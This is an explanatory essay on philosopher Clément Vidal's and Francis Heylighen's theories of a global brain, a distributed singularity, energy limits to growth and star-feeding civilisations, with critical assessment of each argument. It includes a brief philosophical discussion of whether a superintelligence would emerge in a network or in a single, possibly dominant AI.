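# Clément Vidal on the singularity, the global brain and distributed intelligence

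## Who Vidal is and what a distributed singularity means

Clément Vidal is a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-language Free University of Brussels. He writes about the origin of the universe, the search for extraterrestrial life and the far future of intelligence. Part of this work is about the technological singularity, a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast that nobody living before it can predict life after it. In the best-known version, a machine makes itself smarter and smarter. Vidal thinks intelligence beyond the human level is instead forming across the whole network of people, computers and the links between them. He and his colleagues in Brussels call that network the global brain. In recent years Vidal has more often used "noosphere", an older word that literally means "sphere of mind".

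After degrees in philosophy and logic in Paris, Vidal took a master's in cognitive science in 2005, as CLEA's page *Clément Vidal* records, with a thesis that critically examined the analogy between the brain and the Internet. Since 2007 he has worked at CLEA, the Center Leo Apostel, a VUB research centre that tries to join the findings of separate disciplines into a single worldview. He took his doctorate at the VUB in 2013, and his doctoral thesis became the book *The Beginning and the End* (2014), on the meaning of life in a cosmological perspective. Much of his other work is in astrobiology. For instance, he has proposed that some binary stars may be civilisations that feed on a companion star. Vidal's home page lists both the global brain and astrobiology as current research aims.

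Vidal is open about how far he speculates. In the preface to *The Beginning and the End*, he calls a speculation scientific if there are strong reasons to think that future observations will support or refute it, and philosophical if it extrapolates from science to answer a philosophical question. He calls anything beyond that fictional. By this standard, a predicted date for the singularity is a scientific speculation, since events can refute it. The claim that a network of people and machines amounts to one intelligence is harder to test and is closer to philosophical speculation.

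### The global brain and the institute that studies it

Much of the theory behind Vidal's view comes from Francis Heylighen, a VUB professor and CLEA's research director, who studies how organisation arises without an organiser. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) uses the term "global brain" for the intelligent network that people form with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. The network acts as a brain in that it makes decisions, solves problems and discovers ideas. Its intelligence is distributed, meaning that the ability to solve problems arises from the interaction of many people and devices and none of them has it alone.

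*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (Heylighen, 2007) uses Wikipedia as a modest example. A few dozen people edit a typical article. Most of them never meet or write to each other; each reacts to the text the last editor left. Editors tend to keep good passages and remove poor ones, and the article ends up covering more than any one contributor knew. Biologists call this kind of indirect cooperation stigmergy, a word they first used to describe how termites respond to changes other termites have made to their surroundings.

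The idea of a global brain is older than the Internet. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described the noosphere as a thinking envelope around the Earth. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia open to everyone, and in the early 1980s the British physicist Peter Russell coined the term "global brain". Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that because a brain has some ten billion neurons and the Earth will soon have nearly ten billion people, a higher level of organisation should appear once people are connected tightly enough. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy because it doesn't explain how or why the new level would emerge.

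Heylighen tried to supply the missing mechanism. He and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded a small Global Brain Group in 1996, and in 2012 the Global Brain Institute opened within CLEA with Heylighen as director. A donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation paid for it, according to CLEA's *Global brain and the future information society*. The VUB research portal lists Vidal as one of five researchers on the institute's contract, which ran from January 2012 through December 2016. Their task was to develop a theory of the global brain, build a mathematical model and simulation of it, survey the technologies that affect it, and study how all this affects areas such as education, democracy and peace.

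In the model, people and devices are agents connected by weighted links. Problems, questions and opportunities, which the group calls "challenges", travel along these links. When an agent benefits from a challenge, the link that delivered it grows stronger, so later challenges are more likely to take the same route. For example, a patient's question might pass through a friend to a nurse and then to a specialist. If the answer helps, the links along that route grow stronger for the next patient. Neurons that fire in close succession strengthen their connection in a similar way. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen had earlier devised similar rules for the web, strengthening links between pages that the same user visits within a short time. But Heylighen conceded in 2007 that nobody had yet run the algorithm on the whole web.

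Part of the standard definition of the global brain, as in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, is that no person, organisation or computer controls it. Michael Peters, a philosopher of education, finds the idea attractive but incomplete. In PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019), he makes the political objection that somebody owns the wires. Undersea cables carry 99 percent of the Internet's data traffic, and he cites a finding that the number partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had risen eightfold in five years. His objection counts against the claim that nobody is in control, but not against distributed problem-solving, since knowledge can be spread over billions of people while a few firms own the infrastructure.

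### Two senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" covers two ideas that people often treat as one. The first is the intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself or builds a better AI, which does the same again, and the cycle speeds up. The second comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which the value of an otherwise finite function becomes infinite. Applied to history, it means that some measure of progress follows a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. Unlike the intelligence explosion, this curve doesn't specify what causes the growth.

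An exponential curve has no such date. It doubles at equal intervals and, however large it becomes, is finite in every year. A hyperbolic curve proportional to 1/(2040 − year) doubles between 2000 and 2020, again by 2030 and again by 2035. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the forty years from 2000 to 2040. The table compares this curve with an exponential that also doubles from 2000 to 2020, with both starting at 1.

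| Year | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2 | 2 |
| 2030 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2035 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 2039 | 40 | 3.9 |
| 2040 | infinite | 4 |

The two are hard to tell apart for the first twenty years, which is one reason to be wary of anyone who infers a singularity from a short run of data.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two senses. He extrapolated a curve of human development to a singularity and suggested that an AI able to create a more intelligent one might trigger it. The Principia Cybernetica Web entry compares this to a global brain that becomes intelligent enough to improve its own thinking. In a distributed singularity, the self-reinforcing loop remains, but it improves a network that includes people among its working parts.

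### Heylighen's date of 2040

Why should progress follow a hyperbola at all? Heylighen takes his answer from a model of world population by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. It has two equations, in which N is population, T is the productivity of technology, and a, b and c are constants:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the first equation, population grows towards the ceiling bT, the number of people that current technology can support. In the second, technology grows faster when there is more technology and when there are more people to invent things. Population and technology therefore speed each other up. If population keeps to a fixed share of its ceiling, N is proportional to T, and the second equation becomes dT/dt = kT², where k is another constant. Its solution is T = 1/(k(t₀ − t)), the hyperbola in the table, with t₀ as the date of the singularity.

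The curve accounts for over 99 percent of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, but it fails after that because families became smaller. Heylighen suggests that the feedback may have moved from the number of people to their "human potential", since healthier, richer and better educated people invent more, and their inventions make them healthier and richer still. This is plausible, but Heylighen admits that human potential is difficult to quantify.

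Heylighen has some evidence from communication speeds. A courier on horseback carried a letter at about 0.03 bits per second, the telegraph transmitted 3, the first computer links of the 1960s ran at 300, and by 2007 the best optical fibres carried billions. The last jump was by far the largest and took about forty years, so growth was faster than exponential. Heylighen says only that it was "possibly hyperbolic", and a handful of points from different technologies cannot support a stronger claim.

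Heylighen bases his date for the singularity on other people's estimates rather than fitting a curve of his own. Vinge had put it between 2005 and 2030, judging by machine intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2045 from a compilation of technological trends, and Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette at 2052, give or take ten years, from population, economic and financial curves. The earliest and most precise forecast came from Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who in 1960 extrapolated world population to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population stopped following that curve soon after 1962. Heylighen's own figure, around 2040 "give or take a decade or two", is roughly in the middle of these estimates, and he warns against putting much weight on it.

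He focuses on the change of regime. An infinite rate of innovation is impossible, so he reads the singularity as the point where the old curve stops applying because a new kind of system has formed. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called such a step a metasystem transition; the usual example is single cells joining into multicellular organisms. In Heylighen's reading, the next transition joins humanity and its technology into a superorganism, with the global brain as its nervous system. The growth model does not establish this, because the curve would also break down if growth simply levelled off, as population growth has begun to do. The case for a global brain therefore has to rest on the account of how networks learn.

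### Vidal's position and where to find it

Vidal expects much the same outcome as Heylighen but does not agree with him on every step. He holds that a globally distributed intelligence is emerging, and that it can be seen as a major evolutionary transition, one of the rare steps in which separate units join into a larger one. In *Interview with Clement Vidal / Part 2*, he told David Houle (2023) that this intelligence grows as people move mental functions such as memory and calculation out of the brain and spread them around the world. He considers AI an "essential part" of this process rather than a rival to it, since the recent advances in deep learning relied on data that people had put online. He expects an "amazing explosion of AI" between now and 2040–2100, a much wider window than Heylighen's, though "explosion" here need not mean a machine that improves itself. He would not hand every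 decision to AI, at least in the short term.

Heylighen and Vidal differ in emphasis on energy. Heylighen wrote in 2007 that energy was no longer a real constraint for individuals in rich countries, though he granted that present use of many resources is unsustainable. Vidal stressed the limit, writing in the abstract of a talk that the Global Brain Institute (2013) announced to its mailing list that "even if the singularity is near, an energetic bottleneck is nearer". He has also grown impatient with singularity enthusiasts. In a 2021 draft on the noosphere, he complained that they have little to offer on the planet's pressing problems, and the abstract of his 2024 talk *The Noosphere Narrative* accuses them of "blind faith" in technology.

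These views are scattered over two decades. The main texts, most of them on Vidal's publication list, are:

- 2005: *Le cerveau et Internet*, his master's thesis in cognitive science.
- 2013: *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, a working paper with Heylighen and three colleagues, and "A Day in 2060", a short piece of science fiction.
- 2015: "Distributing Cognition: from Local Brains to the Global Brain", a chapter in a book on the singularity that Ben and Ted Goertzel edited. It grew out of the 2013 talk and is his fullest treatment of the subject.
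- 2021: an article on Teilhard de Chardin, with a commentary on Teilhard's essay about the formation of the noosphere.
- 2023: "Extending Planetary Health", on global ethics and governance in the noosphere.
- 2024: *What is the Noosphere?*, a journal article, and *The Third Story of the Universe*, a working paper with Heylighen and Shima Beigi.

Since then Vidal has published mostly on other subjects. The 2025 and 2026 entries on the VUB portal deal largely with astrobiology and artificial life, and none has the global brain or the singularity in its title. Two are close to the subject. In April 2025 he returned to the physical limits he had raised in 2013, publishing a study with Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis on luminosity and mass as limits to the growth of Earth's technology. In November 2025 he, Martin Monperrus and Benoit Baudry released a preprint on whether an AI can become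 a scholarly author.

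## Vidal's 2015 chapter: from mental tools to a planetary intelligence

Vidal set out his argument in *Distributing Cognition* (2015), a chapter in a book about the singularity in its more familiar sense. Heylighen (2015), in *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*, sent colleagues a summary that defines the singularity as the time when machines become vastly more intelligent than humans. Vidal's chapter is the eleventh of twenty-one, right after Heylighen's own, and starts from ordinary tools.

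The chapter's central idea is externalisation, Vidal's term for moving a mental function, such as memory or calculation, out of the brain and into a tool. He argues that the tool first makes its user more capable, then disrupts society as more people adopt it. Finally the tools connect, and a global intelligence forms across people and machines. In the abstract of the seminar behind the chapter, Vidal (2013) wrote that externalising cognition "first empowers the self" and changes society in a second stage. He also considers externalisation a basic cause of accelerating technological change. A plausible reason is that these tools help people invent more tools. For example, written notation made long calculations practical, and engineers now use computers to design computers.

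### Memory, from the brain to the network

Vidal gives writing as an example of externalised memory. Before people could write, they had to memorise anything they wanted to keep. *Storage, Reason, Memory, History*, which draws on Walter Ong's work on oral cultures, describes how storytellers relied on stock phrases and flat characters because these are easy to remember. People don't have to memorise what they have written down. A merchant with a ledger can track more debts than anyone could memorise, and has attention left for deciding whom to lend to next.

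Ancient writers noticed that writing could weaken memory. Julius Caesar remarked that people who have texts put less effort into learning by heart and "let their memories rust". CNRS Le Journal's *Le numérique nous fait-il perdre la mémoire ?* traces the worry to Plato's *Phaedrus*. In it, Socrates tells how a king warned Theuth, the Egyptian god who invented writing, that people would become forgetful because they would trust marks on a page instead of their own memory.

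Writing also changed societies by letting states keep tax rolls and courts enforce contracts between strangers, and it gave people who could read power over people who couldn't. Vidal (2021) explains in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere* that cultural change can outpace biological change because genes pass only from one generation to the next, while ideas and know-how can spread within a generation through books and conversation.

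For most of history these external memories were separate. A scroll in Alexandria was useless to a reader in Rome unless someone copied it. The Internet connected many of them, and an AI model trained on billions of pages can now combine passages whose authors never knew of each other. Software therefore does some of the recalling and combining that readers used to do, which is the last step of Vidal's argument applied to memory.

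### The other functions and a day in 2060

The chapter applies the same idea to computation, hearing, vision, brainstorming, reasoning, navigation, emotions and actions. Some tools replace a mental ability, as a calculator does for mental arithmetic and satellite navigation does for the sense of direction of drivers who follow it. Others, such as microphones and telescopes, add to a sense that keeps working as before. Vidal has handed over some computation himself. In *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature*, Vidal and Kadian (2026) acknowledge using Cursor, an AI coding tool, to perform and double-check some of their calculations.

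Emotions are the hardest item on the chapter's list to externalise. A debt stays in the ledger when nobody is thinking about it, but it is unclear what it would mean for grief to exist outside anyone who grieves. A tool that recognises anger in a caller's voice or produces a soothing reply externalises only the reading and display of emotion, which is less than the list suggests.

Vidal placed a six-page science-fiction story, "A Day in 2060", between his discussion of the separate functions and his account of a planetary intelligence. He told Houle that the story shows how his vision of externalised and distributed functions could unfold. The story is fictional speculation by the standard in his earlier book, so it illustrates the argument but does not support it.

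The chapter then considers kinds of symbiosis that could join biology to machines. Biologists use "symbiosis" for any close and lasting association between species, including parasitism. Some partners become inseparable. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer survive alone. Someone who cannot work without a network is closer to this kind of dependence than someone who uses a notebook and can put it down.

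Vidal also asks what the elementary parts of a global brain would be. In the mathematical model he had published with Heylighen and others, a person or a device can be an agent. If the basic unit is a person with their tools, the global brain needs people, but if software counts separately, it might be able to do without them. The 2013 abstract even mentions a "possible transition to a global postbiological organization", which would no longer be a symbiosis of people and machines because it would have no biological members.

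### Does offloading make people more capable?

The results of experiments with AI support Vidal's second step while people have the tool, but are less encouraging once they lose it. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school over four mathematics sessions. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help. A control group had only books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher.

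All the pupils then took an exam without help. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while those who had received hints scored about the same as the control group. Both groups had used the same underlying AI, so its effect on learning depended on how much of the work it did for them.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar downside among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 programmers tasks with an unfamiliar software library and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those given the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

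Both experiments measured learning over a short period, so neither shows that people lose skills they already have. Vidal could also reply that we should assess the person and the tool together, and that few people regret being slow at long division. But that reply works better for arithmetic than for reasoning. A calculator is almost never wrong, while an AI sometimes is, and someone who never learned the subject may not notice the mistake.

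### Do linked tools make one intelligence?

Even if every tool strengthened its user, those users would not automatically form one mind. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, thinks AI will do much to connect them. She argues that increasingly capable systems will link people, cloud platforms and everyday devices into networks that process information on a planetary scale, evolve goals and behave like agents. But she expects "one or more" such networks. If there were several rival networks, each belonging to a company or a state, they would be distributed intelligences but not a single global one.

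In his 2021 draft on the noosphere, Vidal described the planetary "decider" as "largely non-existing". The decider is the part that would take in information from the other parts and direct the whole. His colleagues' model is meant to work without a central decider by strengthening the links that deliver useful problems and answers.

Financial markets are a useful test of coordination without a centre. Prices combine what millions of traders know without anyone having to collect it all. But Humanities, Arts and Society's *On the Search for Terrestrial Intelligence* points out that markets repeatedly produce bubbles and crises, and that nobody has a model of a network in which every agent tries to predict everyone else's predictions. Even a successful model would change the network once the agents started using it.

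This unpredictability does not rule out a global brain, since neuroscientists can't predict everything a human brain will do either. Market bubbles are a bigger problem for Vidal, because traders who watch each other closely can copy each other's mistakes and judge a price worse than they would have independently. A global intelligence needs links that spread good answers and correct errors, and moving mental functions into tools doesn't guarantee them.

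### Is an energetic bottleneck nearer than the singularity?

Externalised thinking also needs power. In *Stellivore Extraterrestrials?*, Vidal (2016) observes that computers have a primitive metabolism, since they use energy to operate logic gates and give off heat. When a function moves from a brain to a machine, part of its energy comes from electricity instead of food. Vidal therefore claims that energy limits will take hold before any singularity arrives.

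In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's consumption. That is an average of 47 gigawatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use roughly 160 gigawatts. Data centres, which do much besides AI, were already using nearly a third as much power as all human brains together. The IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is around two-thirds as much power as eight billion brains use.

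If data centres' electricity use kept growing at the projected rate of about 15 percent a year, it would reach some 3,700 terawatt-hours in 2040, the middle of Heylighen's range for the singularity. This is a little over an eighth of the electricity the world used in 2024. Supplying that much would be expensive and difficult, but the total does not look certain to stop AI before 2040. Local shortages are a more immediate problem. The IEA warned that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects could be delayed by problems such as slow grid connections.

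The planet's ultimate limit is much further away. Vidal and Kadian calculate that the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, nearly 9,000 times the roughly 20 trillion watts that humanity now uses for all purposes. At 1 percent growth a year, our use would reach that figure in about 900 years, though the waste heat would cause serious trouble long before then.

Vidal's claim is stronger against a singularity in the mathematical sense. If energy use grows in proportion to a curve that goes to infinity, it must exceed any finite supply before the date when the curve becomes infinite. The hyperbola that starts in 2000 and becomes infinite in 2040 reaches 9,000 times its starting value less than two days before the end. In practice, energy would run short years earlier, because nobody can double the number of power stations every few months. The argument is weaker against an intelligence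 explosion, because an AI that improves itself by finding better algorithms might not need much more energy.

### Civilisations that feed on stars

Vidal suggests in his chapter that global brains elsewhere in the universe may already have got past the bottleneck. To imagine how, he extends humanity's growth into the far future. In Centauri Dreams' account of the scenario, our descendants run short of energy even after covering the Earth with solar panels. By then they are no longer biological, and they move the planet closer to the Sun. When that is not enough, they draw matter from the Sun itself.

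The scenario combines two scales of progress. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by energy use, and his second type uses as much as a star emits. Extrapolating from the 1960s, he estimated that humanity would reach that level around the year 5164. The physicist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the size of the smallest things they can manipulate. Vidal expects an advanced civilisation to rank high on both scales, using a star's energy and packing itself into something extremely dense.

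Astronomers know of about a thousand double stars in which a dense body pulls gas from its companion. Vidal conjectures that some of these dense bodies are living civilisations that feed on their companions. He first called them "starivores", by analogy with "carnivores", and renamed them "stellivores" in 2016.

The ordinary explanation, which doesn't require life, is that the dense body is the remains of a dead star (a white dwarf, a neutron star or a black hole) and that gas from the companion spirals towards it through a disc. In the usual model, gas builds up in the disc until it becomes hot enough to flow inwards quickly, after which the disc drains, cools and refills. On a white dwarf, the captured hydrogen can also collect on the surface until it explodes as a nova. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, notes that standard models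 already explain many observations of these systems.

Vidal interprets the same events as metabolism. The on-and-off flow could be controlled feeding, and a nova could be the ejection of waste. He pays particular attention to the heavy elements in nova debris, which the companion's gas does not contain. Astronomers usually attribute them to mixing with material from the white dwarf. Vidal wrote in 2016 that "the jury is still out" on the conjecture, and in 2023 he told Houle that he was "still trying to assess" whether existing astronomical data might contain stellivores.

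In his latest attempt, Vidal and Luciano Kadian compare power density, the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. They calculated it for 130 white dwarfs, 30 neutron stars and 19 black holes that draw gas from companions. The table lists the averages alongside some other values they give.

| System | Power density (watts per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| White dwarfs drawing in gas | 0.14 |
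| Neutron stars drawing in gas | 0.32 |
| Black holes drawing in gas from a companion | 0.41 |
| Supermassive black holes | 0.48 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Modern society | 50 |
| Candle | 100 |

The candidates score far above the Sun, but so do things that Vidal and Kadian don't consider alive. Supermassive black holes, which they included as a comparison group, score highest of the astronomical objects in the table, and a candle scores higher than anything else in it. The white-dwarf figure also assumes that nuclear burning is the main energy source; counting only the energy released by falling gas makes it thirty times smaller. Vidal and Kadian conclude that high power density is necessary for life but not sufficient.

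Predictions about behaviour would be better evidence. *The Beginning and the End* predicts that such double stars should be rare in very young galaxies, because civilisations need time to develop. This is a weak test, since the ordinary explanation also requires stars to live and die first. Vidal also predicts that fast-moving stellivores should head for a nearby star, their next source of food. This is a stronger test, because ordinary astrophysics gives no reason to expect it.

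Vidal and Kadian also compare the candidates with a list of twenty functions that the systems theorists James and Jessie Miller found in all living things. The candidates match up to ten, mostly functions that handle matter and energy, such as taking in fuel and expelling waste. Vidal and Kadian describe the functions that handle information as "crucially missing", except possibly timekeeping. Even on a generous reading, then, the observations suggest a metabolism but give almost no sign of a global brain.

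## Would superintelligence arise in a network or in a single system?

A superintelligence is any system far more capable than people at almost all mental tasks, whether it is one machine or a large collective. Vidal expects a collective one, the global brain. Heylighen goes further and argues that a machine could never become superintelligent in isolation, which would leave the global brain as the only candidate. If he is wrong, Vidal's forecast depends on whether the global brain arrives before a superintelligent machine does.

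### Heylighen's reply to Chalmers

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design ever better AIs. Chalmers also considered a precaution, which was to run the AI in a simulated world sealed off from ours. Heylighen replied in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). The title alludes to a thought experiment about a living brain that scientists keep in a tank and feed with signals. He doubts that a mind in such conditions would become superintelligent at all. His argument has four steps:

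1. Intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world through senses and actions.
2. An AI that improves itself inside a closed system lacks this interaction.
3. Superhuman intelligence therefore cannot arise in a closed system.
4. It can emerge only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies.

The idea that a closed system cannot improve itself much has some merit. A program can rewrite its own code many times, but the only way to tell whether the new version is better at medicine is to check its predictions against something outside the program, such as whether patients recover.

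Games with fixed rules are an exception. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It could learn in isolation because the rules determine exactly what each move does. Nobody can write down the rules of a hospital or an economy that completely, so Heylighen's argument is stronger there.

Heylighen's argument works against an AI cut off from the world, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because an owner can connect a single AI to cameras, laboratories, robots and the Internet. It would then interact with the world and still be one system. To rule this out, Heylighen would have to show that only a network that includes people can interact with the world richly enough. Billions of people do see and handle far more of the world than any machine does at present, but cheaper sensors and better robots could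 reduce that lead.

### How a network could think without a centre

Heylighen's positive case rests on the mathematical model that he, Vidal and three colleagues described in a working paper. In *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, Heylighen treats people as agents that try to get as much benefit as possible from the challenges they meet. He defines a challenge as the difference between two vectors, or lists of numbers:

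challenge = situation − need

The situation vector describes what the agent is experiencing, and the need vector describes what the agent wants. For example, suppose the two numbers in each vector are the temperature of a flat in degrees and the depth of water on its kitchen floor in centimetres. The tenant's situation is (15, 2) and the tenant's need is (20, 0), so the challenge is (−5, 2). For a tenant who needs (15, 0), the challenge would be (0, 2), because only the water is a problem.

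One agent can rarely deal with a whole challenge. A plumber might stop the leak, which leaves (−5, 0) for somebody who can repair the boiler. In the model, any benefit one agent doesn't extract is still available to the next. *Challenge propagation*, another of Heylighen's papers, therefore follows the challenge instead of the agent, to see how a collective processes it.

If the plumber earns a fee, the link that brought the job grows stronger. Links that do more harm than good weaken and eventually disappear. The group wrote a simulation to explore how agents form teams that gain more together than they could separately. But evidence that agents benefit from coordination would not show that a network can outdo a single, very capable agent.

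Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, trace one request through a company. They use letters for its contents, replaced here with invented details. A client rings John to complain about an unexpected charge. John recognises a billing problem but knows nothing about billing, so he passes it to Ann. Ann sees that the charge is a foreign tax, which is Barbara's subject. Barbara works out that the company has taxed the client twice and sends the case to the department for such errors, where Tom recommends a refund, which Jane then pays.

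Nobody in the company knew at the start that this complaint called for a refund. Each person knew one step, and the company reached the answer because the links joined those steps in the right order. If Barbara moves to another office and Ann can't reach her, the company can't help the client, even though all the people and their knowledge are still there. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that the links are part of the company's knowledge.

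The same example shows how a single system could compete. The request needs so many people because each knows only a small part of the answer. An AI that had learned every step could go straight from the complaint to the refund and leave only the payment to Jane. A network's advantage shrinks as a single system learns more of what the network's members know. That advantage lasts longest for local or new facts, such as yesterday's change to the client's contract.

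### Does the network have goals of its own?

A brain pursues goals as well as passing messages. Heylighen and Beigi explain how a network could have a goal that none of its members set. Their explanation uses attractors, which are states that a system keeps returning to after disturbances. If somebody opens a window in a room with a thermostat set to 21 degrees, the temperature falls and then climbs back. We can predict what the room will do by describing it as "wanting" to be at 21 degrees. Similarly, a company or a city that keeps restoring some state of affairs has that state as its goal.

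However, Heylighen and Beigi apply this language to everything. They say a ball "desires" to reach the bottom of a hill and a stone "feels" the force of gravity. They argue that such descriptions are useful when the details are too complicated to calculate, and that mental qualities increase gradually as systems become more organised. Even so, if a rolling ball has desires, the claim that a global brain has goals does little to establish that it is intelligent.

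Heylighen faced related doubts after a talk at a summer school. On the talk's web page, *Towards a Global Brain* (2014), one participant asked whether a collectivity can have a migraine and, if it can't, in what sense it is a mind. Heylighen replied that crude measures of collective feeling already exist. He cited research by his former student Johan Bollen in which a positive mood on Twitter predicted a rise in share prices, as if the network were more willing to take risks when it felt good. Another commenter answered that predicting behaviour doesn't show that anyone is having the feeling. This dispute matters for whether the global brain is conscious, but superintelligence is about ability, which a system could have without feeling anything.

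Heylighen said that a laptop has no goals of its own and extends its user's mind, as a telescope extends eyesight. A participant asked why the same isn't true of the web. If every device in the network only extends somebody's mind, the result may be billions of better-equipped people instead of one new intelligence. The company in the example suggests an answer, since it could solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone. But that makes the global brain intelligent only in the way a well-run company is, and it would have to solve problems far better than such a company to count as superintelligent.

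Some participants worried that the network would strengthen bad links as readily as good ones. Heylighen answered that nobody benefits from spam, so people would come to trust its senders less. This works when receivers can recognise rubbish. A flattering rumour is harder to filter out, because the receiver may enjoy it, believe it and pass it on. Trust here depends on benefit to the receiver, and people can benefit in the short run from false information.

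### "Return to Eden?" and its dangers

In *Return to Eden*, the chapter printed just before Vidal's in the 2015 book, Heylighen (2013) argues that the network's abilities will so far exceed ours that the traditional attributes of God describe them best. He means this in a practical sense, and expects the network to have all four attributes within a few decades. The table gives his definitions, along with the main means of achieving them that HuffPost (2014) listed in a summary of the chapter.

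| Attribute | Practical meaning | Expected means |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing everything needed to solve our problems | AI, online courses, a web that software can interpret |
| Omnipresence | Being available anywhere at any time | Cloud computing, wearable devices, everyday objects with an Internet connection |
| Omnipotence | Providing any product or service at negligible cost | Robots, 3D printing, automated production |
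| Omnibenevolence | Aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number | Education, abundance, closer contact between people |

Much of the first two rows extrapolates from things that already exist. Omnipotence is harder, because software can be copied almost for free but a house still needs land, materials and energy. Vidal's claim that energy will run short before any singularity arrives directly challenges the idea of omnipotence.

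HuffPost calls benevolence the hardest of the four to justify. The argument is that people tend to become less violent as they become richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures. That may well be true, but a system made of such people won't necessarily be kind. Drivers who wish nobody harm still cause traffic jams and air pollution. Heylighen told the summer school that the network succeeds if all its agents satisfy their own needs. One participant objected that people's values cannot all be aligned, and the model does not explain who should give way when two needs conflict.

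Heylighen does expect trouble on the way. He names four main dangers:

- Close connections could let a failure in one place spread to others, as when a broken power line overloads its neighbours.
- "Psychological parasites" could spread through the network and make people lose touch with reality.
- People could lose abilities through an unnaturally passive life. The Turkish pupils who did worse in an exam after practising with a chatbot are a small example of how this might begin.
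- Rapid change could provoke a conservative backlash.

Heylighen proposes precautions, including a "global immune system" for the network, and thinks they may be enough to secure the happy ending. But he concedes that nobody can predict exactly how these disturbances would affect so complex a system, which makes it hard to be confident about that ending. In 2015, in *The Global Brain*, he called his scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and presented it as a counterweight to predictions of doom, including those about superintelligent robots.

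In print, Vidal shares this framework. He co-authored the mathematical model, and his commentary on Teilhard describes the global brain as "almost synonymous with the noosphere" and cites Heylighen's work on it. He also agrees with Teilhard that society is more than metaphorically like an organism, and thinks systems theory can make the comparison rigorous.

The four divine attributes are Heylighen's own, and they fit badly with the rest of that commentary. When Teilhard writes that the universe reaches its "culmination" in humankind, Vidal objects that the word implies evolution is heading for one particular future. A return to Eden implies much the same. Vidal also doubts that the planet has a working "decider" yet, so he is far from calling it omnipotent.

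### Plausible or likely?

In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), an exchange in the 2015 book, a commentator questions this optimism. The commentator congratulates a contributor on showing that a "benevolent Global Brain as de facto world organizing principle" is plausible, but objects that the contributor has not shown it to be particularly likely. Individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before such a global brain has time to develop.

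The dialogue's entry in the Belgian research catalogue doesn't name the commentator or the paper, and it quotes no reply. The target is more probably Heylighen than Vidal, though this is only an inference. The author identifier in the entry isn't Vidal's, and a benevolent global brain that organises the world sounds much more like Heylighen's chapter, the tenth. However, the number 11.1 points to Vidal's chapter, the eleventh.

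The objection is a good one, whoever made it. A believable route to an outcome shows that the outcome is plausible, but showing that it is likely requires comparing that route with the alternatives. Heylighen extrapolates from faster computers, more data and better connections, but these help a company building a single powerful AI just as much. A dominant AI isn't among his four main dangers. He can justifiably leave it out only if the argument against Chalmers succeeds, and that argument doesn't cover an AI with access to the world.

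A single AI could pull ahead because one company succeeds, while a benevolent global brain needs cooperation across the world and must also survive Heylighen's four dangers.

However, an AI would need more than intelligence to become dominant. It would also need chips, power stations and people to maintain them, all of which depend on the worldwide network of production that Heylighen describes. Even an AI cleverer than everyone else could be unable to replace a failed electrical transformer. Both the commentator's scenario and Heylighen's need further argument before they count as likely.

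### What AI in 2026 suggests

Language models are evidence against the strong form of Heylighen's claim that intelligence needs rich interaction with the world, because they learned to write, program and do mathematics largely from text, without a body. At the summer school in 2014, Heylighen said that all robots so far behaved like "stupid zombies" because they lacked intuition and feeling. He added that a true zombie could never pass the Turing test, in which a judge talks with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Language models now pass text-only versions of the test.

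A defender of Heylighen could reply that the models learned about the world second-hand, from text written by people with bodies who had experienced it directly. This is a fair point about where the models' abilities came from, and it supports Vidal's view that AI grew out of what people had put online. But it doesn't show that a superintelligence must remain a network, because a company can train a single model on that writing and keep the model to itself.

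Teams of AI agents look more like the distributed intelligence that the Brussels group had in mind. They now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and they divide up the work much as John, Ann and Barbara did. But the agents in a team may all be copies of the same model, in which case they tend to share blind spots and a single company can switch them all off.

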